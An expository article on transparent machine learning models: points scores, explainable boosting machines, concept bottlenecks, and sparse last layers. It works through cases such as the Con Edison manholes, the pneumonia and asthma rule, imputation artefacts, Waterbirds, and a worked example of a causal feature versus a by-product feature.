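# Transparent models in machine learning: debugging, reliability and data efficiency

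## What is a transparent model, and what is it supposed to do for engineers?

In machine learning, a transparent model is a predictive model whose actual computation, or a named part of it, a person can read and check. Examples include a short list of points that a doctor adds up, a sum of plotted curves, and an image classifier that first names a bird's visible features and then names the species from those features alone. An opaque model, typically an ordinary deep network, is one whose computation people cannot follow directly. Researchers who build transparent models, mostly under the name of interpretable machine learning, expect that engineers can find and repair faults in them, and that the restrictions that keep a model readable may help it learn from fewer examples and keep working in new settings.

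Cynthia Rudin, now a computer scientist at Duke University, traces her interest in such models to the New York power grid. The city's power company, Con Edison, wanted to know which manholes were likely to catch fire or explode. In Quanta Magazine's *Cynthia Rudin Builds AI That Humans Can Understand* (2023), she said that about 1% of Manhattan's manholes did so each year. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls starting with an opaque method, which was "a disaster" because the repairs it led her to suggest made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who helped her correct both the models and the data. She says accuracy rose well above what the opaque method had achieved.

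The data needed a lot of correction. Cable records went back to the 1880s, and dispatchers had typed the trouble tickets in their own shorthand. Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014), in *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, report more than 38 ways of writing "service box". Their model ranked manholes using a weighted sum, f(x) = λ1x1 + ... + λdxd, of features that an engineer would recognise, such as the number of serious events a manhole had already caused, the number of main cables in it, and whether its cover had vents. Steve Ierome, a Con Edison engineer, had proposed that past incidents, even minor ones, would predict serious ones. The researchers at first could not read the tickets and did not trust them, but he turned out to be right. The team also built a "report card" that listed the incidents, inspections and cables behind each prediction. Radeva,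 Rudin and colleagues (2009), in *Report cards for manholes*, say it helped eliminate outliers and falsely predictive features. In a blind test in the Bronx, the top tenth of the ranked list accounted for 44% of the following year's serious events.

Rudin's retellings differ somewhat on the opaque models. According to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), the team tried methods ranging from the most basic to the most powerful and found no difference in performance. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a keynote, says the opaque models looked highly accurate but failed in practice because engineers could not troubleshoot them. Both accounts may be right if most of the improvement came from repairing the data, after which the choice of method mattered little. This is a guess, because none of the three retellings gives figures for the opaque model.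 Much of what the engineers read was also data. The team developed hundreds of features for the ranking model, and a sum of that many terms is too long to take in at a glance.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many engineers keep the opaque model and use a separate method after training to explain its output. This is called post-hoc explanation, and the two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to an input, measures how the predictions change, and fits a simple model that approximates the original near that input. SHAP splits a single prediction into contributions, one from each feature. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) attributes the popularity of this approach to a belief that readable models must be less accurate.

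A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model's computation, so the two can disagree. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes post-hoc explanations as approximations, in contrast to the exact explanation that a transparent model's structure provides. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative unless the user can assume something about the model beforehand, where "uninformative" roughly means that they teach the user nothing about the model's behaviour beyond the prediction itself. If the model's function may be arbitrarily complicated, the user can learn almost nothing about it from the credit assigned to a few features at one point.

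Rudin and Barnett, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count a formula as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if it is proprietary. A proprietary formula may be simple enough to understand once its owner publishes it, but a deep network with billions of weights is still too complicated to understand after its weights are published.

### Four transparent forms

The oldest form is the points score. Each condition is worth a small whole number of points, the points for the conditions that hold are added up, and a lookup table converts the total into a risk. A hypothetical card for manholes might give two points for a serious event in the past three years, one for cable older than 1930 and one for a solid cover. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that lenders have long used such scorecards, typically after cutting each characteristic into bins. 2HELPS2B, a hospital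 score from Rudin's group, predicts seizures from recordings of brain activity and is short enough for doctors to memorise from its name. Finding a good card is much harder than using one, because the designer has to search over combinations of features.

An additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a baseline, and each fj is a curve that depends on only one feature. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a probability p, that scale is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For example, a baseline risk of 1% is −4.6 in log-odds. If the curve for past incidents adds 1.1 at this manhole's value and the curve for cable count adds 0.7, the sum is −2.8, a risk of a little under 6%. Because the effects stay separate, a person can plot each one and see exactly what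 it contributes, as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) points out. The best-known modern version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves out of many small decision trees. However, a purely additive model cannot represent a risk that arises only when two features occur together, such as old cable under a solid cover, unless the designer adds a term for that pair.

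Images need a different approach, because a curve for a single pixel isn't interpretable. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the prediction into two steps, y = f(g(x)). The network g (unrelated to the link function above) turns the image x into values for k named concepts, and f predicts the answer y from those values alone. In one task, the model grades arthritis from a knee x-ray using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who disagrees about the bone spur can overwrite that value and see whether the grade changes.

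There are three ways to train the two halves, and the choice affects how far a person can trust the labels on the concepts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts. The concepts keep their meaning, but in use f receives g's imperfect guesses, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's guesses, so that f can adapt to the errors.
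- Joint training fits both at once and minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential version.

With joint training, g can improve accuracy by encoding extra information in a concept's value. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for this by leaving a single concept in the bottleneck. The jointly trained model had far lower error than a predictor given the concept's true value, so the learned value must have carried information beyond the concept itself. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) favors sequential training as the compromise because it reduces leakage and still lets f train on realistic inputs.

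A part-prototype network classifies an image by comparing its patches with m stored prototypes, each tied to a small patch of a training image. For each prototype j, it computes its similarity sj to the best-matching patch in the new image. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities, w1s1 + ... + wmsm. An engineer can see which patches were paired, such as a patch of wing and a similar patch from a training photograph, and how much each similarity added to the score for a species.

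Both image models are only partly transparent, because the network that detects the concepts or measures similarity between patches is as opaque as any other. If it recognises "webbed feet" partly by the water around them, the bottleneck will show only "webbed feet", and a person reading it will not see that the water influenced the result.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset is a standard test for that fault. Its images are birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new scenes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training images in each class have the matching background, while the test images in each class are split evenly between land and water. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The last column is calculated for a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever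 it detects water.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A causal feature influences the outcome in the world, so changing it would change the outcome. For example, Rudin and colleagues calculated that a manhole's yearly chance of a serious event fell from 1.58% to 0.74% once it had a vented cover. The change from 95% matching backgrounds to 50% is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

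The background rule is right on 95% of the training images and on half of the test images. Average test accuracy can hide this failure. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which introduced the dataset, weights the four groups by their share of the training data when it reports that average, so the rule would still score 95%. Researchers therefore use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, which is zero for this rule. Real networks fail less completely. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached 60% on the minority groups, and a method that used the group labels to concentrate on the worst group reached 83%. That improvement came from extra labels and didn't require anyone to read the model. Worst-group accuracy remains the usual measure, and *Mitigating Spurious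 Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses it to tune its models.

A network could fit all 4,795 training images by using the shape of the bird, or by using the background and memorising 240 exceptions. The training data don't determine which solution it learns. Many datasets can be fitted by many different models that are about equally good, known as the Rashomon set. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one solution over another that fits equally well. Its data efficiency is how few training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

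### Two claims that need separate tests

Transparent models are supposed to help engineers in two ways. First, an engineer can read the model, notice that water counts heavily towards "waterbird", and act on it. Second, the model's structure might help it learn, even if nobody reads it. A model that must first identify bill shape and wing colour, or must add up one curve per feature, has fewer ways to go wrong, so it might need fewer examples or cope better with new backgrounds.

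A transparent model could be easier to debug without needing less training data, and the reverse is also possible. A points score might need as much data as a deep network and still let an engineer catch a bad feature in an afternoon. A concept bottleneck might learn from half the images even if nobody ever inspects it. The idea of transparency now extends to language models trained with readable parts, the subject of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). For these models too, success in debugging or data efficiency would be little evidence of success in the other.

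To test the first claim, an experimenter should give two groups of engineers the same model with the same planted fault and vary only what they can see. One group can read the model's parts, while the other sees only predictions and accuracy figures, or perhaps a post-hoc explanation. The experimenter measures how many faults each group finds, how many false alarms it raises, and how accurate the repaired model is on data where the fault matters. A diagnosis also has to be falsifiable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for a stable part that the diagnosis refers to, a predictable effect when someone changes that part, and clear criteria for success. "The model relies on water" meets that standard if the engineer says beforehand which predictions should change without the water term, then removes it and checks.

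Unlike the first claim, the second should be tested without anyone inspecting the model. The experimenter trains a constrained and an unconstrained version on the same examples, at several training set sizes, and compares their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. Transparent models are often trained with extra information, which can make this comparison unfair. In the bird-species task that Koh and colleagues used, the bottleneck model learned from 112 attribute labels as well as the species, so a plain network that never saw those labels is a poor baseline. The fair baseline is a multitask network, which also learns to predict the attributes but doesn't have to base its answer on them.

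Koh and colleagues also trained a multitask network, which learns the concept labels but doesn't have to base its answer on them. On the full bird dataset, the plain network got 17.5% of species wrong, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the multitask network 16.2%, so the concept labels helped, but forcing the answer through them reduced accuracy. On the full knee x-ray dataset, the plain network's typical error was 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.418 for the joint bottleneck and 0.425 for the multitask network, so the labels could account for most of the bottleneck's gain. These results come from training on all the data, so they are little guide to what the constraint does when examples are scarce. The multitask network would have been the baseline to compare against for that question, but Koh and colleagues left it out of their later comparisons because nobody can correct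 its answer by overwriting a concept.

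## Can reading a model reveal faults that its accuracy score hides?

Engineers normally test a model by setting aside a random part of the data as a test set, training on the rest, and counting the model's errors on the test set. This catches overfitting, where a model memorises quirks of its training examples. It cannot catch a fault that runs through the whole dataset, because a random split puts the fault in both the training and test sets. Waterbirds exposes the background rule only because its makers knew about the backgrounds and balanced them in the test set. An engineer with a hospital database or a year of sensor readings usually doesn't know which special test set to build.

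Testing a model on later data can reveal only faults that change over time. Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, trained a model on operations from 2014 to 2021 at one German hospital and tested it on operations from 2022 and 2023. In both periods, the data covered only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test for heart damage after surgery, which left 9,824 procedures out of nearly 297,000 surgical stays. The tested patients were older and sicker than the rest. The score on the later years doesn't measure how well the model works for patients whom doctors didn't test, so the researchers limit their risk estimates to the tested group.

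Reading the model is another way to look for such faults, and it doesn't require a second dataset. Someone who knows the subject compares what the model computes with what they know about patients, soil or machines.

### How an explainable boosting machine is fitted and read

Most of the evidence comes from the explainable boosting machine, the additive model introduced above. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released its first implementation. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, give a step-by-step account of the fitting, with the settings they used:

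1. Start from a constant, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. Every case gets the same prediction.
2. Take the first feature alone and fit a tiny decision tree, with at most three leaves, to the remaining errors. Multiply the tree's output by 0.01 and add it to the model.
3. Recompute the errors, do the same with the second feature, and continue through all the features. Repeat this cycle up to 5,000 times, stopping early once 50 cycles in a row bring no improvement on a separate validation set.
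4. Add up all the trees that belong to each feature. Since each tree depends on one feature only, the sum is a single curve, made of many small steps.
5. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors for every pair of features, keep the pairs that promise the largest improvement, and train those in rotation as well. Each pair becomes a heat map.
6. Shift every curve and heat map so that its average over the training data is zero, and move the difference into the baseline.

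The rotation and the small multiplier matter when features are correlated. If the first feature could take a large step, its curve would include part of the effect that belongs to the second. Shifting each curve to an average of zero gives its heights a fixed meaning. Otherwise, raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged. The software also repeats the fitting on resampled data and uses the spread between repeats to compute each curve's error bars.

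The heights are in log-odds, as in the manhole example. Suppose a patient's risk of dying is 10.7% before the model includes one feature, and that feature's curve is at −0.3 for this patient. A change of −0.3 in log-odds always multiplies the odds by e^−0.3, or 0.74. The patient's odds therefore fall from 0.107/0.893 = 0.120 to 0.089, which is a risk of 8.2%. The change in percentage points depends on the starting risk, so the same −0.3 would take a patient at 50% down to about 43%.

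Restricting a model to curves and pairs reduces accuracy only slightly on most published tables of data. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On a heart disease dataset, Nori and colleagues report 0.916 for the readable model and 0.870 for XGBoost, a popular opaque method that adds up many deeper trees. On credit card fraud, XGBoost was slightly ahead, at 0.981 against 0.975. Sailer and colleagues found that the readable model scored higher, at 0.730 against 0.698. In the earthquake data that Hsiao and colleagues used, XGBoost was right on 84% of test sites and the readable model on 80%, so the restriction can noticeably reduce accuracy where several features act together.

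### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one of them assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

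The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death described a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who worked on the problem, recounted this history with colleagues in the 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The team could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma feature, but rejected them because it could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma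 lowered risk, but people could see the weight and change its sign.

Caruana and colleagues then returned to one of the original datasets with an early form of the explainable boosting machine. The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The model, trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352, had 46 single-feature terms and 10 heat maps. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk of death. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, a problem the 1990s study had not recognised. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, may seek care sooner and get more of it. They proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk, and investigating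 the other two before doing the same.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later reported the size of these effects in the same pneumonia data. The odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern, and that they missed it because the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain. The network probably had learned it, because the pattern is strong and the network fitted the data well, but nobody could look inside the network to check.

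The pattern did not lower the test score, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Whether it counts as a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know who will die given the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The fault was also easy to recognise, because the asthma term lowers the predicted risk of death and any doctor knows that asthma raises the risk. If hospitals had treated people with asthma badly, the term would have been too high, and a doctor reading it might well have accepted it.

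### Faults in the records

The pneumonia model's heart rate curve also looked odd. It was flat between 38 and 125 beats per minute, a range that includes nearly every healthy heart rate, and it added 0.22 to the log-odds of death there. The curve was lowest, at −0.04, for a heart rate of zero. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, traced this to the records. No patient in the dataset had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. The value was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had considered it normal, and the dataset stored it as zero. With no data in the normal range, the model had interpolated between the scores for dangerously slow and dangerously fast heart rates.

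No test patient falls in the gap either, so the error doesn't affect accuracy on the test set, and people had used this dataset for years without noticing the problem. If a hospital started entering normal heart rates, most patients would fall in the gap, where the model has no data and overstates the risk.

Chen and colleagues found a different fault in MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive care records. One feature, the P/F ratio, measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Values near 1,000 are healthy in these data and low values are dangerous. The model's risk curve falls as the ratio rises, as it should, except for a deep, narrow dip at about 323. Doctors often skip this measurement when a patient's oxygen looks fine, so 60% of patients had no value. The missing values had been replaced with the average of the other 40%, which was 323.6. The patients recorded near 323 therefore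 include a large group with healthy lungs and a small group whose ratio really is about 323. The model predicts the right risk for the large group, so the dip hardly hurts accuracy, but it underestimates the risk for the small group.

Two more sophisticated methods, which estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements, did no better. Both gave ratios well below 1,000 to patients who were probably healthy, which lowered the apparent risk for ratios from 0 to about 800. This may be worse than filling in the average, and it is harder to see because there is no spike.

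Chen and colleagues wrote a detector that looks for spikes so that a person doesn't have to inspect every plot. It measures how sharply each curve bends at each step, marks roughly the most extreme 5%, and checks whether a marked step contains the feature's average. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including a spike in the heart rate curve that the researchers had not spotted by eye. A simple precaution is to give missing values their own code, as Sailer and colleagues did with −999. This puts missing and measured values at different places on the curve, although the model can still learn from the doctor's decision to order a test as well as from its result.

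### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors' decisions often change abruptly at a blood pressure of exactly 80, though the body has no reason to. Lengerich and colleagues therefore searched risk curves for two shapes that treatment rules tend to produce. The first is a sudden jump in risk. To find jumps, they replaced each step with a short straight line and measured how much worse the altered curve fitted the observed deaths. The second is a peak, where risk rises and then falls as a measurement gets worse. They ignored curves that fall and then rise, because the low point is usually the healthy range. Besides the pneumonia data, they used three MIMIC collections from a single hospital, spanning about three decades.

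| Measurement | Shape of the risk curve | Data | Recorded change in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk jumps as pressure drops below 80 mmHg | Pneumonia, 1987–88 | None reported |
| Blood sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L and is lower above 155 than at 145 | All three MIMIC collections | More water and electrolytes |
| Blood creatinine, a sign of kidney failure | Risk is highest at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls | Latest MIMIC collection | More continuous dialysis from 3 and again from 6 mg/dL |
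| Age | Risk jumps at 80; older jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out | All three MIMIC collections | None reported |

The sodium and creatinine cases are the most convincing, because the latest MIMIC collection records treatments, and those treatments become more common at the levels where risk begins to fall. For blood pressure and age, the evidence for the explanation is the shape of the curve. Lengerich and colleagues argue that any accurate model trained on these records has learned that severe excess sodium is less dangerous than a moderate excess. A hospital that relied on such a model could take treatment away from the patients who benefit most from it.

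Some jumps may be noise. The researchers acknowledge that sparse data can produce them, and they refitted the curves on 100 resampled versions of the data to see which ones persist. Caruana says that jumps at round numbers are "almost always" caused by people or policies, but the age curve in the 2015 pneumonia model had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first, through changes in insurance and habits. For the second, they suggested either a change in how doctors treat patients over 85 or an artefact of the model. They attributed an apparent fall in risk after 100 to overfitting, because few patients were that old. A curve this detailed will contain some meaningless bumps, and it is easy to think of an explanation for each.

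### Two engineering cases from 2026

Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, monitored the vibration of a rotary valve in a pilot dairy plant. Their explainable boosting machine classified all 258 test records correctly. The researchers had no physical measurement of wear, so they had labelled a record "anomalous" whenever the total vibration was 0.5 or less, and total vibration was also one of the model's inputs. The model's curve for that input changes sign at about 0.5, so a reader can see that the model has recovered the labelling rule and that the perfect score is no evidence about wear. Two clustering methods, which use no labels, flagged rare bursts of strong vibration in the same data, nearly the opposite of what the label marks.

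The researchers wrote the rule themselves and say that it explains the score. The case therefore shows that a curve can display this kind of fault, but nobody discovered the fault from the curve. Correlated inputs also make the curves harder to read. The label depends only on total vibration, but vibration along one axis got a strong curve too, because the two are closely correlated and the fitting procedure splits the effect between correlated inputs. A serious fault can therefore be spread over several curves, each of which understates it.

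Hsiao and colleagues found an unplanted fault in a model that predicted where the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, had made the ground slide sideways. Their data covered 7,291 sites. In the model, groundwater less than 0.7 metres down reduced the predicted chance of sliding. Engineers expect the reverse, because earthquakes can liquefy waterlogged soil. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and just two of them had slid. The researchers suspect that soil type, which the data lacked, explains why the other 19 did not slide.

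The researchers replaced the implausible parts of the model with shapes that agree with soil mechanics, and test accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of test sites. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites and lacked the same soil data, so the implausible pattern improves the test score. This doesn't prove the correction is right, because the strange curve may be a stand-in for soil type that works well in Christchurch. Only data from another earthquake could settle which version to trust. The researchers also changed three curves and three heat maps together, so the loss of five points isn't all due to groundwater.

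Hsiao and colleagues found a similar problem when they used SHAP to explain two opaque models, XGBoost and a random forest, after training. Both models lowered the predicted risk at many sites where the shaking was strongest. However, SHAP did not let the researchers correct the models directly. Even in their readable model, they could not establish the physical meaning of the most influential term, the heat map for elevation and shaking, so they left it unchanged.

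### A readable last layer on a deep network

The last step of a deep image network is simple, even though the network has no curve to plot for each input. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called deep features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 deep features, so with 1,000 classes its last layer has about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the earlier layers unchanged and refitted the last one so that most of its weights were exactly zero.

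They used a method called the elastic net. In its simplest form, for predicting a number y from deep features x, it chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/2N) Σ (yi − β0 − xi·β)² + λ [ α Σ |βj| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ βj² ]

The first part is the average error over N examples, and the second is a penalty on the weights. The absolute values in the penalty push weak weights to zero. The squares keep the fit stable when features are correlated, since absolute values alone tend to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. α sets the balance between the absolute values and the squares, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The solver starts with λ so large that every weight is zero and lowers it in stages, which produces a series of layers from empty to full. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest layer in this series whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

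On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2% when the model used only 20 to 30 features per class. A toxic-comment classifier's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.5% with fewer than ten features per class, and an insult classifier's rose from 72.7% to 77.1%. The largest drop, from 83.3% to 77.4%, was on a dataset of ten kinds of scene.

Keeping the ordinary layer and reading only its largest weights gives a poor picture of the model. When the researchers kept only the ten largest weights per class on ImageNet, the ordinary layer's accuracy dropped to 58.5%, while the sparse layer still reached 69.8%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, the ordinary layer still reached 55.2%, but the sparse layer reached only 10.8%. Much of what an ordinary layer does therefore depends on the many small weights that nobody would read.

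Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. They showed online workers pictures representing five of the deep features that a layer used for some class, with their weights but without the name of the class. The workers then picked the best match from three photographs. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Over 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary layer, where guessing would give 33.3%. Some of this gap is built into the task, because five features are a good share of what a sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny share of the 2,048 in the ordinary layer. Predicting what a model will do is also easier than noticing that it does something wrong.

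The researchers' stronger evidence comes from faults they found in two toxicity classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The first was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had retrained the second to stop this. With a sparse last layer, identity words made up 27% of the words representing the first classifier's features for toxicity. In the second, they made up none of those words but 43% of the words representing features for harmless comments, so the retraining seemed to have reversed the bias. To check, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of comments that the second classifier had correctly labelled toxic. It then labelled 74.4% of them harmless. The version with its ordinary last layer made the same error 62.2% of the time, so the sparse layer had not created the bias. Earlier work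 had needed comments labelled by identity group to measure the first classifier's bias, but the researchers found this reversed bias by reading the features.

Workers looked at ImageNet photographs that strongly activated the same deep feature and described what they had in common. Their descriptions revealed that the model linked chain-link fences to the class "ballplayer" and water to "snorkel". Pasting a fence or water into other photographs changed the model's answer accordingly. For more than 30% of the sparse model's mistakes, setting one deep feature to zero was enough to correct the answer. Workers agreed that the pattern behind the wrong answer was visible in the image for about 70% of the mistakes they reviewed, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

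All of these findings depend on knowing what a deep feature responds to, which the sparse layer does not reveal. It shows, for example, that feature 1,211 counts heavily towards "snorkel", but that feature is the output of an ordinary opaque network. To name the features, Wong and colleagues used LIME and feature visualisation, which generates an artificial image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. Both are post-hoc methods and can mislead. Images generated from standard networks are often hard to make out, so the paper's main examples come from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The features of such networks tend to look more natural, but this one's accuracy on ImageNet was only 61%. A feature labelled "bill" can therefore be responding to the water behind the bird, just as a named concept can in a bottleneck model.

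## Is a feature that a model relies on a cause, and does it matter in new settings?

When Wong and colleagues pasted water into photographs, their classifier's answer moved towards "snorkel", which showed that the classifier depends on water. We already know that water doesn't turn an object into a snorkel, but people often lack this kind of knowledge about the features in hospital or census records. A transparent model shows what its own output depends on, but finding out what the real outcome depends on takes outside knowledge, an experiment or data from several settings. In the pneumonia model, asthma lowered the predicted risk even though it raises the real risk.

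Koh and colleagues make the same distinction for concept bottleneck models. A radiologist who overwrites a concept changes a number in the model, not the patient's knee. In their hypothetical example, swelling accompanies severe arthritis but doesn't cause it. Making a knee swell would then not cause arthritis, but a bottleneck model could still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong swelling value could improve the prediction.

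Anyone who uses a model to choose a treatment needs to know about causes. Many researchers think that causes also matter to people who only want predictions. They argue that the mechanism producing an outcome tends to stay the same when its surroundings change, while other correlations appear and disappear, so a model built on causes should stay more accurate in a new hospital or a new state.

### A cause and a by-product

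Suppose y is the severity of a disease, x is a patient's exposure to its one measured cause, and e stands for everything else that affects severity. A blood test s then reads the severity with some error u:

y = x + e

s = y + u

All of these average zero, and x, e and u are independent. x and e each have variance 1, and u has variance 0.25. The disease causes the test result, so changing the result would not change y.

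A model that uses only x predicts y = x. It is wrong by e, so its mean squared error is 1. A model that also uses the test can do better, because s − x equals e + u, which is a noisy reading of e. The best estimate of e multiplies this reading by the share of its variance that comes from e, which is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The prediction is therefore x + 0.8(s − x), or

0.2x + 0.8s

The model's error is 0.2e − 0.8u, so its mean squared error is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. The by-product has four times the weight of the cause, and including the by-product cuts the mean squared error by 80%.

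The weight of 0.2 on x correctly describes how the model uses x, but it understates the effect of x on the disease. If someone raised x by one unit, y would rise by one unit. The prediction would also rise by one unit, with 0.2 coming directly from x and 0.8 from the test result s, which rises with y. If a laboratory error raised s by one unit, the prediction would rise by 0.8 even though the patient would be no sicker.

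Now suppose both models are used unchanged in a new setting. If the variance of u becomes v, the full model's error is 0.04 + 0.64v, which reaches 1 when v = 1.5. If s becomes unrelated to y and x but keeps its variance of 2.25, the full model is wrong by 0.8x + e − 0.8s, and its error is 0.64 + 1 + 0.64 × 2.25 = 3.08. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Change in the new setting | Error using x and s | Error using x alone |
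|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Noisier test, with variance of u at 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Noisier test, with variance of u at 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test unrelated to the disease, same spread | 3.08 | 1.00 |
| Test reversed, s = −y + u | 5.96 | 1.00 |
| Exposure no longer matters, y = e | 0.24 | 2.00 |

Dropping the blood test reduces error only if the noise in the test rises more than sixfold. Beyond that point, the full model's error can grow without limit, while the causal model's error stays at 1. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general guarantee that the causal model has the smallest worst-case error when the features may change arbitrarily. This holds if the data include all the direct causes and the mechanism producing the outcome stays fixed.

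The second condition fails in the last row. Exposure no longer causes the disease, perhaps because everyone has been vaccinated, so the causal model predicts poorly. The blood test still measures the disease, whatever caused it, so the full model loses little accuracy. A by-product is therefore a spurious feature only if its link with the outcome fails where people use the model.

### Equally good models can disagree about importance

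One way to measure a feature's importance is to drop it, refit the model and see how much the error rises. In the example, the error rises from 0.2 to 1 without s but only to 0.22 without x, so x has very little importance by this measure even though it is the only cause in the data.

The weights are also less certain than they look. Moving the weight of x by a and the weight of s by b adds a² + 2ab + 2.25b² to the error. The middle term is negative when the weights move in opposite directions, so such changes add little to the error. Among models whose error is within 5% of the best, the weight of x ranges from 0.07 to 0.33. Depending on which of these models an engineer reads, they might conclude that exposure hardly matters or that it matters almost five times as much.

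The problem is worse when two features are exact copies. Suppose the hospital stores the same test result in two columns. Any two weights that add up to 0.8 then give identical predictions on the original data, so the importance of the first column can be anything from 0 to 0.8. If the second column breaks in a new hospital and fills with unrelated values of the same spread, a model that put all the weight on the first column still has an error of 0.2. A model that split the weight evenly has an error of 0.92, and one that used only the second column has an error of 3.08.

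A feature's importance across the Rashomon set is therefore a range, and any single transparent model shows one point in it. That point depends on the fitting method. Boosting tends to share an effect between correlated inputs, while a penalty on absolute weights tends to pick one of them. Agreement among good models wouldn't show whether a feature is a cause either, since every model within 5% of the best puts most of its weight on the blood test.

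### Checking whether a feature is a cause

| Check | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the feature in the input and watch the prediction | Whether the model depends on it | The swap alters nothing else, and someone already knows whether the right answer should change |
| Compare the feature's link with the outcome across settings | Whether the link is stable in those settings | The settings differ enough, the outcome's mechanism is the same in all of them, and no important cause is missing |
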